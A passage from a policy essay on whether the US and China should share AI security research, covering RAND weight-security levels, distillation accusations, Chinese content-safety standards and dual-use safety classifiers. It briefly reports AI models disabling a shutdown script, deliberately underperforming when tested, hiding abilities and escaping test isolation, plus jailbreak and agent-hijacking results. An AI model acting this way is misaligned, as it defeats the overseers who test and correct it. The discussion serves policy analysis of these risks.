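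A company's defences include guards, staff routines and decisions about which alarms to watch, and few of these would work as well if everyone knew about them. Cryptographers would object that a good defence should hold even when the attacker knows everything about it except the secret key. They publish their ciphers so that other experts can try to break them. This objection supports publishing general designs, but not describing how a particular company uses them.

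### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal or copy a model, estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, and set a security level (SL) to match each class. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
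|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on monitored servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Strict limits on access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies, which can each mount more than 100 a year | Confidential computing, four independent layers |
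| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than other secrets. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, and most employees never need to read the whole file. But an engineer can remember an idea about how to design or train a model and take it elsewhere. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some ideas away. An engineer who explained a company's weight security to a rival might therefore also reveal how its models work.

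RAND mainly recommended keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people use them, and hiring outside teams to test the defences. It also recommended confidential computing, which was not yet ready for commercial use in 2024. It judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 231 days to copy. But a service that sends five words a second to each of a million people at once needs about 30 megabytes a second, which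 is enough to copy the same file in under 19 hours.

A rival's developers could protect their own models using the general idea of limiting data transfer speeds, but a company's exact limit and the amount of traffic that triggers its alarm would mainly help a thief.

### How laboratories measured up in 2025 and 2026

Companies rarely say which level they have reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 11 policies that cover weight security, but a policy does not show how well a company's defences work. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A company that did so would fall short of SL2.

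*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, put the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would mean they can probably stop most criminals but not a determined state. This is one author's broad judgement, without a rating for each company. The essay credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting how much data can leave its network.

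The same essay lists several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 the company accidentally exposed information about its Mythos Preview model and, later, the source code of its programming tool. In April, on the day of the model's limited release, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach it. The essay does not report any theft of weights. If none were stolen, Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

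The paper recommends that companies start by raising security to at least SL4 for their riskiest internal models. These include versions without safeguards, which could do more damage if stolen than the models on sale. Better security would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company.

Researchers have published a good deal on how to reach the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first version of an open standard for AI data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes how engineers could use proven technology to build a data centre for running models, although its users would have to accept fixed software and limited connections. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level. Chinese engineers can read all three, so America still withholds mostly the details of how particular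 companies and agencies protect themselves.

### Finding a flaw serves both repair and attack

Security engineers and attackers both start by finding a flaw in software and confirming that it can be exploited. The engineer then repairs the flaw, while the attacker uses it to break in. An AI system that excels at finding and confirming flaws is therefore useful to both, so a state cannot share one for defence without also helping its rival attack.

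Companies face this problem with their own customers. When a model refuses requests that could help an attacker, it also refuses many requests from people protecting hospitals or banks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of an existing model.

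OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, needed tighter limits. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

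OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but restrict its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government, people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any are foreign. The company planned to admit more defenders later through the Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune noted that OpenAI sees sales of defensive tools as critical to its revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to widen access.

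A Chinese hospital might need these functions as much as an American one. But OpenAI would struggle to confirm that the hospital's security team would not pass what it learned to an intelligence agency. The testers could instead use Astra to find flaws in software used in both countries and report them to its maintainers. Once the maintainers released a fix, the Chinese hospital could install it without access to Astra.

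### The distillation accusations of September 2026

Even perfect weight security would not stop a rival from training its own model on the answers of an American one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. They wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use and "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called this practice, known as distillation, the core of the companies' development strategy.

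The agencies are unusually specific in their accusation, naming the American models that the companies used and the skills they were trying to copy. They claim, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. American companies had already published some figures. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

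The public evidence is weaker than the detail suggests. The agencies' section on attribution mostly lists models and skills, without account records that an outsider could check. Some of the dates also conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the stated period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems do not disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

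China rejected the accusation as "groundless", according to The Straits Times. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

If the agencies are right, American companies have a strong reason not to tell Chinese researchers how they detect distillation, since the companies under suspicion could use the information to avoid detection. The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. This could interfere with safety research, because a Chinese evaluator who got a poor answer from an American model would not know whether the model was weak or the company had degraded the answer on purpose.

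### The case for partial sharing

The United States might want to steal a Chinese model, but it would not want a terrorist group to have it. China has the same reason to care about security at American laboratories. This shared interest in preventing non-state misuse is the best argument for helping a rival protect its weights. The argument applies only to models whose developers keep the weights private, because anyone can download weights that are public.

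A state could use RAND's security levels to help a rival without giving up its own ability to spy. SL3 should stop most criminals and dishonest employees, but not the leading intelligence agencies. An American expert could therefore advise a Chinese company on reaching SL3 without doing much to keep American spies out. Many of the measures follow public standards, so the advice would also reveal little about America's best defences.

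That is also a weakness of the proposal, since Chinese companies can already read those standards. It would be useful to add practical information, such as warnings about criminal groups that target AI companies, or lessons from thefts that both sides have investigated.

The gap in hacking ability between criminals and states may not last. IFP expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more capable, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that the best models may already rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. If criminals with a capable model can do what previously only an intelligence agency could, a company will need SL4 or SL5 to keep them out. Those levels would also obstruct the helper's spies, and helping a rival reach them would reveal more about the helper's own methods.

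### Common standards for protecting weights

Bucknall and colleagues accept that each company must keep its own security measures confidential, but think countries could develop shared technical frameworks. They propose joint work on three things:

- cryptographic methods designed for very large files of weights
- ways for a third party to check a company's security without getting access to the weights
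- common specifications for connecting AI systems to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that guard secret keys

ISO/IEC 19790 is a precedent for countries agreeing on security requirements while keeping their own designs and keys secret. It is an international standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. It sets out what a module must do, such as control who can use it, and leaves manufacturers to decide how. The current American standard, FIPS 140-3, is based on it.

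The precedent is encouraging for devices but covers only part of the problem. A cryptographic key is small enough to stay inside one sealed module, whereas a model's weights are spread over many chips that use them constantly, and engineers need to work with them. RAND recommends developing devices like hardware security modules for AI. A common specification could help with that, but it would not stop an employee from taking a bribe or a company from leaving a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

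States have also had reason to distrust each other's cryptography. American and international standards once included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. The American standards agency withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents led many experts to conclude that the NSA had built in a way to predict the numbers. This history would give Chinese engineers a reason to distrust an American proposal for a standard to protect weights. Developing the standard in public and letting each country choose its own cipher would reduce the risk of a hidden backdoor.

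Rivals would find it harder to check each other's security than to agree on requirements. Bucknall and colleagues compare such checks to nuclear safeguards inspections, which confirm that no material has gone missing. But a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so counting cannot reveal the theft. Inspectors would have to examine the defences, which a company would want to hide from a rival.

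Each country could use its own inspectors instead. RAND's study of compliance regimes found that a good regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The two governments could agree on the requirements and each handle the rest itself, but neither would then have much proof that the other was enforcing them.

### Disclosing flaws in shared software

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and waits for a fix before publishing the details. Two rival governments could promise to do this for software that both countries depend on, such as the programs that run hospital networks. They would not have to reveal how they found the flaw or which of their own systems it affected.

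The main obstacle is that intelligence agencies spy by using flaws others don't know about, and once a flaw is repaired, no one can use it. Better AI may weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone else discovers a given flaw. If an agency keeps the flaw secret for a year, the chance that someone else finds it in that time is about 22%. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 20%, the yearly chance rises to about 93%. Criminals or the rival are then much more likely to find the flaw while the agency's own country is still exposed to it.

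AI has also reduced the time available for repairs. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a flaw and confirming that it is exploitable fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A disclosure agreement would therefore need contacts who can act within hours, and a government could not spend weeks deciding whether to warn the software's maintainer.

Neither government could verify that the other was reporting every flaw it found, and each might disclose minor flaws while keeping the most valuable ones. But every repair would protect users in both countries, and a state that disclosed honestly would lose only the chance to exploit the flaws it reported. The agreement could therefore be useful without much trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, made a similar point about the proposed alert system for AI incidents. He told The Straits Times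 that he thought it required the two sides only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities.

### Would a state protect weights it might want to steal?

A government may want to steal a rival's model weights to learn what the model can do, or to be able to disable it in a crisis. Helping the rival secure its weights makes both harder. The United States did not face this problem when it described nuclear locks to the Soviet Union, because the locks restrained Soviet officers without protecting Soviet missiles from an American attack.

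In an invented example, a state deciding whether to help its rival with security loses 100 if criminals steal the rival's model and gains 10 if its own spies do. Helping is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the value of the spying the state gives up.

| Help given | Criminals' chance of theft now | Criminals' chance with stronger AI | Spies' chance | Net gain now | Net gain with stronger AI |
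|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Up to SL3 | 1% | 15% | 25% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Up to SL5 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 1.7 | 16.2 |

As long as criminals are weak, the helper does best by bringing its rival only to SL3, because it gains most of the protection and loses little of its ability to spy. Once AI makes criminals much stronger, helping the rival reach SL5 is worth far more, even though the helper's spies lose almost all their access.

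The table leaves out the danger to the helper's own models. If the theft of its weights would also be a loss of 100, the extra help would be worthwhile only if it raised the rival's chance of stealing them by less than about 12 percentage points. A government could not reliably estimate that increase, and its security agencies would probably assume the worst.

The rival might also refuse security technology it was offered. RAND's SL5 allows a company to buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers, which would rule out equipment from the country most likely to attack it. China would have good reason to reject American security devices for its most important models, and the United States would reject Chinese ones. Both could still use a public standard they had checked themselves, or install a patch after reading its code.

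## When safety includes political control of content

A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing a banned protest would do well on two of the tests for sharing research. It has almost no capability spillover, because it only makes the model answer fewer questions, and it gives neither side a military advantage. It fails the shared-danger test, because the protest threatens only one government. But that test works only if both sides agree on what counts as a danger. Measuring spillover also depends on a definition of safety. Ren and colleagues, for example, had to decide which answers counted as safer before they could compare safety with capability.

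Chinese regulators use the word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". They apply it both to the danger that people will lose control of AI and to content security, which means keeping AI output within legal and political limits.

### What Chinese providers must test before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public on the mainland. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that companies have duties before launch, such as security assessments and filing with regulators, and continuing duties afterwards, such as controlling content. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms. A developer that only publishes a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service.

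Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the technical committee TC260 wrote its basic security requirements to set a clear standard for that assessment. TC260 published them in February 2024, and a more detailed national standard, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tsinghua University helped draft, took effect in November 2025. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the content prohibitions in a 2023 draft generally matched China's older rules for online content.

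The national standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

| Group | Types | Examples | Minimum test questions for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion; harming the national image; promoting terrorism; pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
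| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright; revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health; defamation; invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The test of a model's output has four main parts:

1. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types, and updates them every month.
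2. People check the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random. Software checks the answers to at least 1,000 as well. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
3. The provider asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. The provider asks at least 300 questions that the model should answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of them.

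The questions in the last part cover subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". To pass, a model therefore has to discuss political subjects in an acceptable way rather than avoid them altogether.

The provider must also sample each source of training data and reject any source whose content is more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy". CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies are competing fiercely.

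Passing the test is weak evidence that a model avoids the dangers that most concern frontier-safety researchers. The 31 types of risk do not explicitly include biological weapons or loss of control, although advice on making a weapon could fall under endangering national security or health. The 90% threshold also applies to all the sampled questions together rather than to each type of risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one type, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could give unsafe answers to all 25 and still pass. That may be tolerable for defamation, but a single useful answer about a pathogen could help someone kill thousands of people.

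### The TC260 framework and frontier dangers

TC260 deals with frontier dangers mainly in a separate document, which it has revised each September. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), already covered loss of control. In it, TC260 acknowledged that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

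SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the 2025 version also introduced principles for grading risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the framework about the abuse of open-source models. The framework also covered social change, and China Daily quoted its warnings about emotional dependence on chatbots and AI upending conventional views of employment, childbirth and education.

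TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the main change was the attention to agents, whose online actions can now have physical effects. The framework is guidance rather than law, but Wen expects regulators to judge companies against it.

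Parts of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) resemble a Western laboratory's safety policy. One passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. Western companies plan for similar dangers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, almost the same four areas as DeepSeek's new policy. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that can do advanced AI research, where self-improvement would probably begin.

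| Subject | What Framework 3.0 describes | Overlap with Western frontier-safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | AI development may accelerate beyond human prediction and control | Strong |
| Deceiving evaluators | Models may hide their abilities or disguise what they have done | Strong |
| Escape from tests | Models have broken out of isolation and entered real systems to improve their scores | Strong |
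| Jailbreaks | Attackers may get a model to produce "illegal information" | Partial, because Chinese law also forbids some political speech |
| Export controls | Some states use them to cut off China's supply of chips and software | None; Washington uses them to protect its lead |

The fourth row matters most for sharing research. A criminal who disguises a request for a poison recipe and a student who disguises a question about a banned book are both trying to get past a model's safeguards, and both could count as the same kind of attack under the framework.

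Other parts of the document also have political aims. According to a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, it lists threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", and its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty.

Some Chinese officials seem to give political content a higher priority than loss of control of AI. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six AI risks, beginning with hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten China's political system. Loss of control was not on the list, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Siddiqui and colleagues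 also found overlap in policy documents.

American and Chinese engineers could therefore work on how AI models escape test environments without discussing political speech. They would find it harder to keep the institutions separate, because TC260 writes both the framework and the content standard. An American who helps the committee improve its methods for one may also be helping with the other.

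### American rules and measurements of political content

The American government also treats some political content as a fault in a model. In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology.

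The order is much narrower than the Chinese system because it covers only what the government buys. A company can still sell any model to anyone else. But a company that trains one model for all its customers may change it for everyone to keep a federal contract. Someone also has to decide what counts as neutral, and the order is not neutral itself because it names one side's beliefs as the problem. A Chinese official could fairly cite the order when an American complains that Beijing mixes politics with safety.

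American evaluators have measured political content too. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. According to NIST, the models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. DeepSeek's most secure model also responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

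Both governments would want to fix the weakness to jailbreaks, at least where it helps criminals. The result for political narratives is harder to interpret. A ratio of four could mean 4% compared with 1%, or 80% compared with 20%. The ratio also depends on whose narratives the evaluators choose. Suppose each country writes 100 questions that invite a model to repeat the other government's misleading claims. A Chinese model repeats 20 of Beijing's claims and five of Washington's, while an American model repeats five of Beijing's and 20 of Washington's. Each government could then truthfully report that, on its own test, the rival's model repeated four times as many misleading claims as the domestic one.

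Deciding which claims are false can also be political. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) tested five leading Chinese chatbots for a private company that rates news sources. They counted "Taiwan is a part of China" among the false claims. That is a position in a dispute over sovereignty, whereas an evaluator can check who won an election. An auditor who separated these two kinds of claim would report a different failure rate.

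The language of the questions also affects how much censorship an evaluation finds. CAISI found heavy censorship in the Chinese answers of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, but relatively little in its English, Spanish and Arabic answers. An evaluator who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

A model that denies well-documented events is unreliable, so customers have good reason to want these measurements. But evaluators should report them separately from tests of jailbreaks and hijacking. An overall "safety" score that combined the two would make it easier for Beijing to dismiss the security findings as propaganda.

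### How one classifier can serve two purposes

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories. A company can place one in front of a chatbot to block harmful requests:

1. The company writes rules for what the classifier should block.
2. People, or another model, label thousands of requests as "block" or "allow".
3. The classifier turns each request into numbers that represent its meaning, then combines them into a score.
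4. Training adjusts how much each number counts, until the requests labelled "block" usually score higher than the others.
5. The company sets a threshold, and the chatbot refuses any request that scores above it.

The labels used to train a classifier determine what it blocks. Real classifiers use thousands of numbers, but suppose one uses only two. Let *x* be how much a request concerns making weapons and *y* how much it concerns political protest, both from 0 to 1. If the labels mark weapons requests for blocking, training might produce the score 4*x* − 2. If they mark protest requests instead, the same training might produce 4*y* − 2. The chatbot refuses any request with a score above 0.

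| Request | *x* | *y* | Score with weapons labels | Score with protest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a nerve agent? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 (block) | −1.6 (allow) |
| How do I organise a peaceful march? | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.6 (allow) | 1.6 (block) |
| How do vaccines work? | 0.2 | 0 | −1.2 (allow) | −2 (allow) |

A filter for political content uses the same training software and threshold as a filter for weapons content. An engineer who knows how to build the weapons filter needs only new labels to build the political one.

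Under the Chinese standard, providers can use classifiers to filter forbidden material out of training data, check the model's answers during testing, and screen what users type. They must also set rules for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden content. A better classifier could therefore affect what a model is trained on, which questions it answers, and who may use it.

### Whether sharing the classifier assists censorship

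Explaining the basic method would teach a Chinese company almost nothing new. China's national standard already describes classifiers that cover all 31 types of risk. Meta has published the weights of its safety classifier, Llama Guard, since 2023, and users can replace its list of forbidden categories with their own.

An unpublished improvement could make more difference. False alarms annoy customers, which limits how much a company can censor without losing business. Suppose a new method cuts the share of ordinary questions that a filter wrongly blocks from 5% to 0.5%. A provider could then run ten filters, each for a different forbidden subject, and still wrongly block only about 4.9% of ordinary questions if the filters make their mistakes independently (1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.049). The improvement that makes a weapons filter less annoying would also make broad censorship harder to notice and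 less likely to drive customers away.

Research on resisting jailbreaks can also help enforce political censorship. People in China who want to discuss a forbidden subject may use indirect wording or invented scenarios, as criminals do. A classifier that detects these tricks in general will catch both groups.

Some improvements are much narrower. A filter might work well because it recognises chemical structures or the steps of a laboratory procedure, which does not help it identify political opinions. Before sharing a method, researchers could check this by retraining the filter to block something harmless, such as questions about cookery. If it blocks cookery as accurately as it blocked weapons advice, it would probably block political speech too. If it is far less accurate, the method is much safer to share. A test of capability spillover would not reveal the difference, because neither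 kind of filter makes the chatbot more capable.

### Excluding all content work

One policy would be to share nothing that helps a rival control the content its models produce. The strongest grounds for this come from *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, in which the advocacy group Human Rights in China writes that Chinese law obliges companies to build the party's censorship into their models, through alignment training as well as keyword filters. An American researcher might reasonably refuse to contribute to that even slightly. A complete ban is also easy to follow, because nobody has to predict how a method will be used.

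Teaching a model to refuse requests for nerve agents is also content work, so a ban on sharing such work would give up some of the safeguards most likely to protect both countries from terrorists. The 94% result for DeepSeek suggests there was a good deal to improve. Supporters of a ban could reply that Chinese companies have their own reasons to fix this and enough skill to do it without American help. That is plausible for the leading companies but less convincing for smaller ones, and criminals will look for the weakest model available. A complete ban therefore seems to give up too much, unless its supporters think that any contribution to censorship is wrong whatever the benefits.

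### Sharing methods but not labels or data

Alternatively, the two countries could exchange methods for building classifiers while keeping their labels and training examples private. This would protect the most dangerous material, because a good set of labeled examples for a weapons filter contains realistic requests and perhaps correct answers. American researchers would also avoid helping to write a list of forbidden opinions.

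A censor already has a list of what to block. The Chinese standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each type of violation of "socialist core values". Withholding American labels keeps weapons knowledge from spreading, but it doesn't help a Chinese user who wants to discuss politics.

A defender of this policy could answer that most of the methods are already public, and that the retraining test would identify the new ones that deserve more caution. For those, the two sides could reverse the arrangement, with an American company supplying a finished classifier for chemical weapons and keeping the training method secret. The recipient could use the classifier immediately but would learn less about how to build one for another purpose. The transfer would have to be private, because anyone with a copy could try thousands of disguised requests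 until one got through. The policy would then preserve most of the protection against terrorists with a modest increase in censorship.

### Leaving content rules to each state

The two governments could also agree not to discuss each other's rules on speech. This is close to the sovereignty principle in the TC260 framework, and it would spare American officials from defending the order on "woke AI" in talks about runaway agents. The nuclear locks are a precedent, since Washington shared them without asking Moscow to change how it treated dissidents.

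Critics can object that a state's content rules also affect users abroad. Human Rights in China writes that DeepSeek's political controls reach international users, and Lin and Sadeghi found pro-Beijing claims in English answers as well as Mandarin ones. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that the effect abroad can be much smaller, so it probably varies between models and subjects. Critics can also object on moral grounds, because the people whose speech the filters block have no say in the bargain.

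Supporters can reply that foreign customers can test a model in their own language and choose another, and that a government can stay silent about censorship in a technical meeting and criticise it elsewhere. Neither reply offers much help to users inside China. Leaving censorship off the agenda is sensible, since a dispute over Taiwan could easily end a discussion about escaped agents. But that rule is a poor guide to what a state should share, because giving a rival a better filter goes well beyond keeping quiet about how it uses the one it has.
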